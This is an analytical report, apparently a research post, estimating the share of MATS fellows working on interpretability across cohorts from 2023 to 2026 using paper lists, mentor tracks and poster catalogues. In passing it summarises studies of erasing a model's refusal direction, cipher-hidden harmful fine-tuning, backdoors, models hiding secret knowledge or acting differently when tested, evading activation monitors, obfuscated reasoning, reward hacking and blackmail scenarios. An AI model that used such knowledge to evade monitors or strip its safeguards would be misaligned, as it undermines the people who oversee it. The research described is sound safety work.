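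MATS credits 32 fellows on the 19 papers, and 12 of them (38 percent) worked on the nine interpretability papers. Victoria Krakovna is the senior author of two of the other papers, but she was not a mentor that winter, so those papers probably belong to an earlier cohort. Without those two papers, the share is 12 of 26 fellows, or 46 percent. This is close to Kidd's figure, but the list includes fewer than half of the cohort's fellows, and interpretability fellows may have been more likely to publish.

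The best published figure for mechanistic interpretability alone is 37 percent of talks, which is also the figure to compare with the one-fifth for summer 2023. The share of fellows was probably lower, at about 31 percent (44 × 37/52) if mechanistic work made up the same proportion of interpretability among fellows as among talks. That is roughly 20 fellows, half of them mentored by Nanda.

### MATS's plan to reduce the share

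Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability was "relatively over-represented" in the cohort. They said that MATS would reduce the field's share when it next selected mentors and allocated places, and would increase the shares of evaluations, oversight and control. They also noted that mechanistic interpretability remained popular with prospective mentors and applicants.

A commenter who works in AI policy put more of the responsibility on MATS. The commenter argued that because MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows, its choices partly shaped the cohort's interests, and that it probably gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. Kidd replied that governance mentors were hard to find. MATS had approached seven for summer 2023, but only one was interested, and it had tried again that winter with little success.

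The shortage of governance mentors can explain only a small part of the interpretability share. Five more governance fellows would have lowered it from 44 to 41 percent. MATS could have changed the share more by adjusting the size of each stream, since most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for. If MATS had given Nanda four fellows instead of ten and the other six to mentors outside interpretability, the share would have been 22 of 63, or 35 percent, which was MATS's target for the following summer.

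## MATS in summer 2024 and winter 2024-25

A reader who still saw many interpretability mentors on MATS's list for summer 2024 asked when the promised reduction would begin. Ryan Kidd replied, before the program started, that MATS intended to have 35 percent of fellows' research on interpretability, 27 percent on oversight and control, and 17 percent on evaluations and demonstrations. MATS does not seem to have published the actual shares, but the cohort's papers suggest that interpretability took more than the planned 35 percent. Better data exist for winter 2024-25, when MATS placed 23 percent of fellows with interpretability mentors.

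### The plan for summer 2024

The summer cohort had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to MATS. Applied to 90 people, Kidd's percentages give the following numbers.

| Research area | Winter 2023-24, reported | Fellows out of 63 | Summer 2024, planned | Fellows out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 28 | 35% | 32 |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 11 | 27% | 24 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 11 | 17% | 15 |
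| Everything else | 21% | 13 | 21% | 19 |

Under this plan, the cohort would have grown by 27 places, about half of them for oversight and control. Interpretability would have gained about four fellows, but its share would have fallen by nine percentage points. Rocket and colleagues had said that MATS would also give evaluations a larger share, but Kidd's figure for evaluations was a point lower than in the winter.

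Kidd based the plan on the available mentors and MATS's research priorities, and he expected interpretability to remain the largest area. The number of fellows can still differ from the plan after MATS has chosen its mentors. For winter 2024-25, MATS aimed for 80 fellows and ended up with 77, partly because some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them.

### Eleven mentors out of 39

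Erik Jenner, one of the summer mentors, answered the same reader by counting names. He found 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39 (28 percent) that summer, and estimated about 8 out of 23 (35 percent) for the previous winter. He thought the difference might be small, and it would be if the winter number was seven (30 percent).

Jenner left out Stephen Casper, Nandi Schoots and himself, though MATS had listed all three under interpretability. Including them, MATS listed 14 of the 39 mentors, or 36 percent, under interpretability. Schoots's projects seemed to Jenner closer to the science of deep learning, which studies how neural networks learn in general.

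The project descriptions in MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability*, which apparently date from an earlier cohort, support Jenner's decision about Casper and himself. Jenner proposed work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it is reaching an answer in an unusual way. He hoped it would bring some of the benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand the model, so it falls outside the narrow count but inside the broad one. Casper proposed removing dangerous knowledge from models, restricting models to their intended uses, and finding better ways to identify dishonesty. The first two aim to control a model, so much of his list falls outside the broad count too.

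If 36 percent of mentors were to supervise 35 percent of fellows, MATS must have planned to give interpretability mentors about as many fellows each, on average, as other mentors. But Neel Nanda pointed out in the same discussion that streams differ a lot in size, and the summer papers are evidence of this. Sixteen fellows wrote papers with Nanda, with Arthur Conmy (another interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind) or with both. Two of them may have been in other streams, since Michael Pearce also wrote two papers with Lee Sharkey, and Joseph Miller's only listed paper is a review with 29 authors. Co-writing a paper does not prove that the other fourteen were in Nanda's or Conmy's stream, although MATS's *Adam Karvonen* confirms it for two of them. If all fourteen were, these two of the 40 mentors (5 percent) supervised 16 percent of the cohort, and the plan would have left only 18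 fellows for the other 12 interpretability mentors.

Jenner's count is hard to check because MATS's page for the cohort names only 17 of the 40 mentors. A narrow count of interpretability mentors would include Nanda, Conmy, Sharkey, Adam Shai and Jesse Hoogland, or 29 percent of the 17. This is close to Jenner's 28 percent, but the 17 are not a random selection. They do not include Jenner, Schoots or Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a winter mentor who wrote the Sokoban paper with one of the summer fellows.

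### What the summer papers show

MATS lists 35 papers for summer 2024 and credits 50 fellows on them. Fifteen (43 percent) are on mechanistic interpretability, and nine of those build, test or use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations with a few active features at a time. Researchers hope that people can tell what each feature stands for.

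Javier Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a language model recognises a person or a film. Changing these features made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

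Of the fifteen papers, seven are about the autoencoders themselves and one reviews open problems in the field. These eight are further from the core of the definition because none is mainly an attempt to explain a particular behaviour. They belong in the narrow count because they are about how to find the features that such explanations depend on. Excluding them would leave seven of 35 papers, or 20 percent.

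The broad count adds two papers. Sviatoslav Chalnev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to measure what steering does inside a model, then used the measurements to steer with fewer side effects. Jack Youstra and colleagues studied attacks in which customers fine-tune a company's model on harmful data hidden in a cipher. Their probes detected these attacks with over 99 percent accuracy.

Two more papers are doubtful cases. Probing was only part of the study of backdoors by Sara Price and colleagues. Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to erase biology knowledge from small models by suppressing autoencoder features. They used interpretability tools, but not to explain anything.

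| Definition | Papers out of 35 | Fellows out of the 50 credited |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 15 (43%) | 21 (42%) |
| Broad, without the doubtful papers | 17 (49%) | 25 (50%) |
| Broad, with the doubtful papers | 19 (54%) | 29 (58%) |

The last column counts fellows with at least one paper of the relevant kind, so a fellow with several papers of that kind is counted only once. Twelve fellows have more than one paper, and Pearce has three, all on mechanistic interpretability. These repeats make little difference here, but they could in a shorter list.

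Unpublished work is a bigger problem, since about 40 of the 90 fellows have no paper on the list. Some of them probably published nothing. MATS surveyed the 36 fellows who stayed on for four more months after winter 2023-24 and found that 75 percent had published results in some form, including blog posts and code. Others may have produced something that MATS does not count as a paper. MATS's *Matthew Farr* describes a summer fellow who has since been developing his MATS research on a type of AI risk and its implications for interpretability. Neither he nor his two mentors appear on the cohort's page, and his project would be hard to classify even if it were listed.

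The missing projects probably cover a different mix of subjects from the listed ones, because an experiment on the activations of a small open model can become a paper fairly quickly, while a governance project may end in a memo. Some listed papers also include work from after the summer. One, which tests whether models would blackmail or betray a company that used them, cites a 2025 publication in its abstract. Fellows who stayed in research therefore had more time to produce a listed paper than those who left.

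### Did MATS meet the target?

Kidd probably based the target on fellows' mentors, so the fairest test is to classify the fellows with papers by mentor too. That adds four fellows who wrote with Conmy to the 21 in the narrow count, for a total of 25 interpretability fellows with papers. If MATS met its target of about 32 exactly, only seven of the 40 or so fellows without a paper worked on interpretability. In that case, 78 percent of interpretability fellows had a listed paper, compared with 43 percent of everyone else.

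The winter before, interpretability fellows were about as likely as others to have a listed paper. In that cohort, 12 to 16 of about 28 interpretability fellows had a paper on MATS's list, depending on how one classifies Alex Turner's stream, as did 16 to 20 of the other 35. If the two groups were also equally likely to have a listed paper in summer 2024, interpretability fellows made up about 50 percent of the summer cohort.

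MATS therefore probably exceeded its target, but the evidence is weak. This conclusion assumes that MATS listed every paper under the right cohort, which it may not have done the previous winter. The plausible range of 35 to 50 percent is too wide to show whether the share fell from 44 percent. A list of the 90 fellows by stream would resolve the uncertainty.

### Demand and selection in winter 2024-25

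Along with the summer plan, Kidd posted a chart of the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors who had applied for summer 2024 or winter 2024-25. Interpretability was the most popular area among both applicants and potential mentors. The chart measures demand for places, and at most 7 percent of the applicants were in the summer cohort. It also combines two cohorts and includes potential mentors whom MATS might turn down.

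The selection of mentors for winter 2024-25 shows how different a cohort can be from the people who apply. That time 87 people applied to be mentors, and together they wanted 223 fellows. MATS published the numbers for each track except for one applicant, who is missing from the breakdown. (The agency track covers theories of how agents behave and cooperate, and how to give them the right values.)

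| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 29% | 18 (23%) | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 61% | 24 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 57% | 17 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 8 (10%) | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 10 (13%) | 1.7 |
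| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS accepted seven interpretability mentors. It accepted half of the applicants from the other four tracks, and at that rate it would have accepted 12 in interpretability. Estimating the cohort's research from applicants' interests would overstate interpretability's share of mentors by ten percentage points.

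The reason for the low rate is unclear to outsiders because MATS kept the individual ratings private. Twelve advisors from across the field scored the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew well. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of at least 7, and some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. Six of the twelve advisors worked on interpretability, including Nanda and Sharkey, so the field had sympathetic judges. Interpretability applicants may have scored lower on average, or MATS may have passed over those with middling scores because it already had enough people in the field.

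Interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, more than mentors in any other track. This made up some of the difference by raising interpretability's share from 18 percent of mentors to 23 percent of fellows. The advisors also influenced this, because MATS used their recommendations and ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor would get.

### How much of the fall was a change of labels?

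MATS listed 36 percent of its mentors under interpretability in summer 2024 and 18 percent in winter 2024-25. About 5 points of that 18-point drop came from reclassifying two mentors who had been under interpretability in the summer. For winter, MATS moved Jenner to oversight and control and Casper to evaluations. If both had stayed, interpretability would have had 9 of the 38 winter mentors, or 24 percent.

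The same list puts Turner under agency. Turner is in the broad counts for earlier cohorts, so the winter's broad count could include up to ten mentors (26 percent). The effect on the share of fellows can only be estimated, because MATS gave totals by track, not by mentor. If Jenner, Casper and Turner each had two fellows, which was the cohort average, the broad share was 24 of 77 fellows, or 31 percent.

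The narrow share was lower, between 4 and 7 of 38 mentors, or 11 to 18 percent. The list has only five of the seven interpretability mentors. Nanda, Conmy, Sharkey and Garriga-Alonso clearly qualify. Nina Panickssery is a less clear case because she is known for steering as well as for her part in the refusal study. The range allows for her and the two missing mentors.

All of these figures are based on the tracks of the fellows' mentors, which MATS itself called coarse. Checking what the fellows went on to do would require a list of finished projects with the fellows' names.

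The share of fellows working on interpretability very probably fell from the previous winter's 44 percent, by about 21 points on MATS's labels and about 13 if the three mentors in other tracks are counted. MATS placed 18 of the 77 fellows in the interpretability track, and the broad estimate is 24. An unchanged share would have required 34, so classification errors would have to be large to account for the fall.

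## MATS in summer 2025, counted from the project catalogue

MATS filed 11 of the 71 posters (15 percent) from its summer 2025 cohort under interpretability. Some of the 11 do not involve a model's internals, while a few posters in other tracks do. Classifying each poster by its main method puts interpretability's share at 10 to 18 percent under a broad definition and 4 to 8 percent under a narrow one.

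### The labelled count

MATS published the catalogue on 9 September 2025, less than three weeks after the symposium. It lists the fellows, mentor, one track and a two- or three-sentence abstract for each poster. MATS did not publish totals by track, so all catalogue counts in this section were made for this report.

The catalogue repeats projects, so counting them takes some care. Besides the main list of posters, it has ten spotlight talks and six posters from sessions for remote fellows, and those six posters are also in the main list. A few people appear under two versions of their name, such as Eyon Jang, who is listed as Yeonwoo Jang on the poster for the same project. Bruce Lee is on two posters but counts as one fellow below.

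| Track | Posters | Fellows named | Mentors named | Spotlight talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 (30%) | 30 (34%) | 14 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 14 (20%) | 17 (19%) | 12 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 11 (15%) | 16 (18%) | 7 | 1 |
| Agency | 9 (13%) | 9 (10%) | 7 | 1 |
| Governance and strategy | 8 (11%) | 8 (9%) | 7 | 1 |
| Security | 8 (11%) | 8 (9%) | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 88 | 45 | 10 |

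The mentor column adds up to more than 45 because eight mentors had posters in more than one track. MATS's page for the cohort mentions five tracks, but the catalogue has six headings, of which only Security was not a track the previous winter.

Interpretability has a larger share of fellows than of posters because its fellows worked in pairs more often. There were 1.5 fellows per interpretability poster and 1.2 per poster in other areas.

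According to MATS, the cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the poster session showed every fellow's project. The catalogue names only 88 fellows, and it is unclear why the other ten are missing. The interpretability track's share of the whole cohort was 16 percent if none of those ten worked in it and 27 percent if all of them did. The expected share is much closer to the lower figure, since ten fellows with the same mix of tracks as the other 88 would include about two in interpretability.

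Twelve of the 57 mentors are also missing from the catalogue. Some may have been second mentors, because the catalogue gives a single mentor for all but two posters. Seven mentors had posters in the interpretability track, which is 12 percent of all 57, or 16 percent of the 45 named. Two of the seven also had posters in other tracks. Interpretability accounted for one of Joe Benton's four posters and one of Xuandong Zhao's two. Counting each mentor only for the fraction of their posters in the track reduces the seven to 5.75, or 10 percent of 57.

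One of the ten spotlight talks was on interpretability. MATS invited the speakers based on their mid-program research plans, so the talks are a small selection of the cohort's work. A single different invitation could have doubled interpretability's share or reduced it to zero. The share is not comparable with the 52 percent of talks in winter 2023-24, when the symposium was not limited to ten invited teams.

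A better comparison is with the previous cohort, in winter 2024-25, when MATS placed 18 of 77 fellows (23 percent) in the interpretability track. In summer the track had almost as many fellows, 16, but the cohort had grown to 98 (making the track's share 16 percent). On these figures, interpretability lost share because MATS put its new places in other tracks. MATS chose the summer cohort's 57 mentors from 115 applicants, but there is no breakdown of the applicants by track, so it is unclear whether those in interpretability were again less likely to be accepted.

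### Neel Nanda's eight fellows

Nanda supervised four of the 11 posters in the track, with two fellows on each. His stream had eight of the track's 16 fellows, although he was one of 57 mentors. Six more interpretability mentors had the other eight. Without his stream, the share of named fellows labelled interpretability would have been 10 percent (8 of the remaining 80).

The catalogue seems to be complete for this stream, because *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda's call for applicants to a later cohort, also gives the number of his summer fellows as eight. Five of them arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda adds that his research interests had changed "a fair bit" from some of his earlier work, which matters for the narrow count below.

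The catalogue doesn't include Nanda's training phase, which also produced interpretability research. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They computed a steering vector from the activations of a base model, which is a model before it has been trained to reason at length. Adding the vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model finetuned from that base model, but not in the base model itself. Jake Ward, who had trained in interpretability under Nanda, then did his research phase in a different stream, under Paul Riechers.

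As before, the figures here cover only the research phase. For the later cohort, Nanda planned to train about 32 people and keep about eight. If the summer's training phase was the same size, including the trainees who weren't kept would roughly double the labelled share, to about a third.

### Two posters that do not use model internals

Atticus Wang's poster on reward models is the easiest to remove from the interpretability count. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, so its odd preferences can spread to the language model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose traits that might earn high scores, based on a set of scored answers. They then produced versions of each answer with and without a trait and compared the rewards. A trait counted as a bias if the reward model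 preferred it and a second language model, used as a judge, did not. They varied and tested the most promising candidates over further rounds.

A leading reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words when users asked for political opinions. It also rewarded invented details in answers about events that never happened. Ten of 17 candidate biases replicated on new data.

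All of this requires only the reward model's inputs and outputs, so the project meets neither the narrow nor the broad definition. It could still be called interpretability, because it aims to find out what a network has learned to prefer, and Wang and colleagues place it within "automated interpretability methods". MATS may also have put the poster there because his mentor, Arthur Conmy, works in interpretability. But if describing a model's preferences from its outputs counted as interpretability, many evaluations would count too.

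"Chunky Post-training", a poster by Seoirse Murray and Timothy Qian, fails for the same reason. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, from which it can pick up accidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The paper's first tool finds such failures by generating prompts with different combinations of features, scoring the replies, and reusing the features that led to the worst ones. It does not need access to a model's internals.

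Their second tool traces a model's failures back to its training data. They applied it to Tülu 3, whose training data is all public, and found that many failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset. Explaining why a model behaves as it does is also the goal of interpretability, but this tool explains the behavior by looking at the training data, which neither definition covers.

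### The other nine posters in the track

Three posters clearly meet the narrow definition. Aashiq Muhamed's is about how models acquire reasoning by reusing features that they had before fine-tuning.

Jake Ward's poster with Riechers, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), also involves fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone would not count as interpretability, but here it is designed to be readable. A LoRA is a small addition to a model's weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. Rank 1 is the smallest kind, and its activity at each point in a text is one number per component, which a researcher can compare with what the model is writing. According to the poster, the rank-1 LoRA recovered 73 to 90 percent of the improvement in reasoning, and its activations corresponded to recognisable reasoning concepts.

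The third is Christina Lu's poster on personas. She averaged a model's activations over its responses in each of many roles, and looked for the main directions in which the averages differed. One direction runs from the model's usual assistant character towards other characters and affects how willing the model is to play a role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the resulting paper, reports that a model can drift along this direction in some conversations where nobody is trying to change its character. The direction is a learned feature, so the project belongs in the narrow count.

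Two more posters meet the broad definition and may meet the narrow one. Oliver Daniels trained decoders that take a model's activations and write out the intermediate steps by which it answered a question. Such a decoder resembles a probe that produces sentences, and probes alone do not meet the narrow definition, but the steps it tries to recover are part of the model's computation. Anna Soligo and Ed Turner studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to behave badly in general. They used interpretability techniques to control the behaviour and concluded that it arises because general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than the narrow kind. Their explanation concerns what training does to a model, but it is unclear from the abstract how far it depends on particular features or circuits.

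Andrew Qin and Tim Hua steered models that behave differently when they detect a test. The broad count excludes steering used to control a model, but they used it to reveal how the model would behave in normal use, so their poster counts as broad. It does not count as narrow, because suppressing a model's awareness of being tested does not explain the behaviour that follows.

The last three are doubtful even under the broad definition. One is Bartosz Cywiński's project on secret knowledge. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. In one case, the model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. A second, smaller model then tried to guess the secret using information from various techniques, including four that used only text and three that read activations,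 one of them based on sparse autoencoders.

The activation techniques consistently helped, but the text techniques worked better. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Cywiński and colleagues spent a large part of the study using interpretability tools to detect something the model was hiding. Whether those tools count as the main method depends on how much weight one gives to training the models and to the text techniques.

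Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan's chain-of-thought project is mixed in a similar way. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argued that a long written chain of reasoning is easier to study by the sentence than by the token. It found that a few sentences, usually ones where the model makes a plan or backtracks, have an outsized effect on the reasoning that follows. The poster's abstract mentions some methods that use a model's internals and others that do not. The project explains the reasoning by identifying important sentences, so the narrow definition excludes it. It meets the broad definition only if most of the work used the internal methods.

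Lily Sun and Nick Jiang's poster, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), raises a different problem because it uses a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability to study text. A language model processes documents, and a sparse autoencoder already trained by the company Goodfire turns the model's activations into a list of up to 65,536 features with verbal descriptions. Researchers can then use the features to compare two collections of documents, find correlations in them, group them or search them. Unlike the summer 2024 papers on how to find features, this project takes them as given, so it falls outside the narrow count. It uses activations mainly to describe the documents, but if those documents are another model's answers, the method also describes how that model behaves, so the poster could fit the broad definition.

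### Posters in other tracks

Benjamin Sturgeon's poster on the representation of self, filed under evaluations, is the strongest candidate to add. He used probes and steering to find a model's concept of itself, and changing that representation affected how readily the model referred to itself. The poster clearly meets the broad definition. It might also meet the narrow one, for the same reason as Lu's, but its abstract gives less detail about what the representation explains.

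Jiachen Zhao's poster, also listed under evaluations, proposes tests of whether a model really uses each step of its written reasoning. It also reports a "Don't-think" direction in the activations that makes a model disregard a step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) appears, from its authors and subject, to be the resulting paper, and most of it is about the tests. Zhao and colleagues change the numbers in one step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs. If confidence falls from 90 to 80 percent in the first case and from 50 to 20 percent in the second, the score is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. They call steps with scores close to zero "decorative".

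The score requires only text and the model's output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues then subtract the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps. Adding the resulting direction can make a model follow a step it would have ignored, including one with a deliberate error. The poster gives this finding about as much space as the tests, so the project is a doubtful case for the broad count.

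Two posters under oversight and control are also doubtful. The monitoring half of "Weight Steering and Monitoring" fits the broad definition, but the steering half does not. "Can LLMs learn to evade previously-unseen activation monitors?" is about detection that uses activations, but it focuses on a model trying to defeat that detection.

The count excludes three other posters that only sound like interpretability. Jorio Cocola and Dylan Feng's "Concept Poisoning: Probing LLMs without probes" trains a model to produce certain patterns when certain concepts are present, then uses its outputs to detect its internal states. Elyas Obbad's "Deepening Safety Alignment through Semantic Steering" does not mention activations or weights. Krishna Patel's "Capability Shaping with Gradient Routing in Mixture of Expert Models" uses gradient routing, a training method also excluded from the winter 2023-24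 counts.

### The resulting range

The table gives the decision for every poster in the interpretability track and for the four serious candidates from other tracks.

| Poster | Track | Fellows | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in finetuned reasoning models | Interpretability | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-1 adapters | Interpretability | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Persona subspace | Interpretability | 1 | Yes | Yes |
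| Decoding latent reasoning | Interpretability | 1 | Doubtful | Yes |
| Narrow and emergent misalignment | Interpretability | 2 | Doubtful | Yes |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Interpretability | 2 | No | Yes |
| Secret knowledge | Interpretability | 1 | No | Doubtful |
| Chain-of-thought interpretability | Interpretability | 2 | No | Doubtful |
| Sparse autoencoders for text data | Interpretability | 2 | No | Doubtful |
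| Reward model biases | Interpretability | 1 | No | No |
| Chunky post-training | Interpretability | 2 | No | No |
| Representation of self | Evaluations | 1 | Doubtful | Yes |
| Faithfulness of reasoning ("Don't-think") | Evaluations | 1 | No | Doubtful |
| Weight steering and monitoring | Oversight and control | 1 | No | Doubtful |
| Evading activation monitors | Oversight and control | 1 | No | Doubtful |

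Adding up the decisions gives the following shares.

| Definition | Posters out of 71 | Fellows out of the 88 named |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by MATS | 11 (15%) | 16 (18%) |
| Narrow, clear cases only | 3 (4%) | 3 (3%) |
| Narrow, with doubtful cases | 6 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Broad, clear cases only | 7 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Broad, with doubtful cases | 13 (18%) | 17 (19%) |

The labelled share is in the upper part of the broad range. Counting about half of the doubtful cases would give ten posters, or 14 percent, which is close to MATS's total, though the two counts would not include all the same posters.

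The narrow share is much lower than the labelled share, and it remains lower under any reasonable treatment of the doubtful posters. Including the two sparse autoencoder and chain-of-thought posters from Nanda's stream would bring the count to eight posters, or 11 percent. The ten unnamed fellows add more uncertainty. In the unlikely case that all ten did mechanistic interpretability, the narrow share of fellows would reach its upper limit of 17 of 98, or 17 percent, and the broad share would reach 28 percent.

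These decisions also depend on when one looks at a project. Several of the papers came out months after the symposium, and the balance between text and activations may have changed by then. The posters are closer to what fellows did during the program, but a short abstract may leave out the method.

### The effect of single labels

Each poster has only one track, so a count by track misses any interpretability in the other 85 percent of posters, such as Sturgeon's. It also includes posters that could have been listed under evaluations. These are the interpretability-track posters on secret knowledge, reward models, chunky post-training and evaluation awareness.

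If MATS had given two labels to those four posters and to the four candidates from other tracks, and each label counted as half a poster, the interpretability track's total would still be 11, because it would lose two posters' worth of credit and gain two. Single labelling can therefore give a reasonable total while misrepresenting what the category contains.

The interpretability share would have been higher if each poster could have had several labels, each counted in full. Rocket and colleagues counted talks that "featured" interpretability in winter 2023-24, which is a looser test than having it as the only label. The nearest equivalent for summer 2025 is the 11 labelled posters plus the four candidates, or 15 of 71 (21 percent), still far below that winter's 52 percent. The change in labelling therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two cohorts, even if a generous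 reader found some interpretability in several more posters.

Counting each fellow under one track overlooks side projects. Allison Qi appears in the catalogue only on an oversight and control poster, "Science of Unsupervised Elicitation", but she is also an author of *Chunky Post-Training*, with MATS among her affiliations. Emil Ryd is also on an oversight and control poster, and is the second author of the paper on secret knowledge. Some projects also belong to two programs. *The Assistant Axis* credits both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the AI company Anthropic runs, so a total for all fellowships could count it twice.

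### What a count by mentor would have shown

Classifying fellows by their mentors' fields would have overstated the narrow count for this cohort. Nanda and Conmy, both clear narrow cases in the counts of earlier mentors, together supervised ten fellows in summer 2025. Only two of the ten, Soligo and Ed Turner, worked on a project that might meet the narrow definition. Classifying by mentor would have counted all ten, but at most seven fellows in the whole catalogue meet the definition.

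The broad count has the same problem. The broad estimate of 31 percent for winter 2024-25 included the fellows of Erik Jenner, Stephen Casper and Alex Turner. Casper is not in the summer catalogue, but Jenner had one fellow there and Turner had four. Adding those five to the 16 fellows in the interpretability track gives 21 of 88, or 24 percent.

However, none of the four posters by these mentors' fellows looks like interpretability. Alex Turner's fellows presented "Changing the Training Prompt to Reduce Reward Hacking", "Decimating Reward-Hacking by Encouraging the Model to Hack" and "Output Supervision Can Obfuscate Chain of Thought", and Jenner's presented "Can Models Obfuscate Their Reasoning on Purpose?" Counting by mentor therefore gives a higher share than even the most generous count by project, which is 19 percent of fellows. If mentors' fields were as poor a guide the previous winter,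 the estimate of 31 percent was too high, and the broad share fell less between the two cohorts than it appears to have.

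## MATS in 2026, when the tracks no longer name interpretability

MATS dropped its interpretability track in late 2025, so there is no labelled count for summer or autumn 2026. The descriptions of the summer 2026 streams suggest that about 10 percent of fellows did mechanistic interpretability and 15 to 25 percent did interpretability in the broad sense. These estimates are weaker than those for summer 2025 because they depend on what mentors proposed. MATS does not seem to have published a project catalogue for any 2026 cohort.

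### When the label disappeared

MATS still had an interpretability track in July 2025, when its *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* described six tracks for that summer's cohort. The poster catalogue of 9 September covered the same six subjects. When applications for summer 2026 opened on 16 December, applicants chose among five tracks: empirical, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* preserves a March 2026 copy of MATS's page with these dates and tracks. The tracks therefore probably changed between September and December 2025. Applications for winter 2026 opened around the end of August, so it is unclear which set of tracks that cohort had.

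The five tracks lasted only one cohort. MATS had seven for autumn 2026, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship apply by June 7th* describes two of them as new: biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Technical governance and compute infrastructure were no longer separate tracks.

Most interpretability research now falls under the empirical track, which MATS defines by its use of hands-on machine learning experiments. The track also covers control, oversight, evaluations, robustness and model organisms (models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it). It is the largest track, and MATS gives no totals for the subjects within it.

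The series for the interpretability track ends with summer 2025, and the empirical track can't continue it because it covers more than interpretability. In summer 2025, the three tracks that would mostly have fallen under it (oversight and control, evaluations, and interpretability) had 46 of the 71 posters. Treating "empirical" as the successor to "interpretability" would therefore show a rise from 15 percent to about 65 percent, even if every fellow had kept doing the same research. Recording zero for 2026 would be just as wrong, since interpretability research can fall under the empirical track.

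MATS has also changed its older pages. Its page for summer 2024 now describes the five-track system, although MATS listed 14 of that cohort's 39 mentors under interpretability at the time. Reconstructing the old labels requires copies of the pages from before the change.

Some mentors' profiles still have interpretability tags, but these are a poor substitute for track names. On MATS's *Team Shard*, Alex Turner is tagged with agent foundations, interpretability and alignment training methods, but according to his profile he now works on training methods. Lucius Bushnaq has no tags on MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, although he works on taking networks apart to see how they compute. MATS's list of papers doesn't help either. For example, its entry for the review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues gives the MATS fellow's name and the abstract,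 but no track.

MATS still recruited for interpretability after it dropped the name from its tracks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists interpretability among the careers the program prepares people for, alongside alignment, security and governance.

### Winter 2026

By July 2025, MATS had confirmed 46 mentors for the winter 2026 cohort, its ninth. Seven (15 percent) fit the narrow count: Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Arthur Conmy, Adam Shai, Paul Riechers, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland. The broad count also includes Turner, Erik Jenner, Nina Panickssery and Samuel Marks, who has published on both probes and circuits, for a total of 11 (24 percent).

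MATS confirmed these names about six months before the cohort started, so the final list may have differed. Without Turner and Jenner, whose fellows presented no interpretability projects in summer 2025, the broad count would be 9 of 46, or 20 percent.

When he invited applications, Nanda planned to train about 32 people online for five weeks and take about eight of them into the research phase, which ran from 5 January to 27 March 2026. MATS's *Winter 2026* does not break the cohort down by subject. If the cohort had 98 fellows, like the previous one, Nanda's planned eight would be about 8 percent of it. As with earlier cohorts, this count excludes people who only did the training.

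### The streams of summer 2026

Summer 2026 was the largest MATS cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The page describes the streams but does not count them by subject.

The other main source is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website that analyses applications to the cohort. It dates from 10 May, shortly before the program began. Its figures of about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers are consistent with the cohort size that MATS announced, and the site's detail suggests that its author had access to internal data. Another of its pages, *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, reports that 108 people had accepted offers. If that number excludes the eight people Nanda selected separately, the total is 116.

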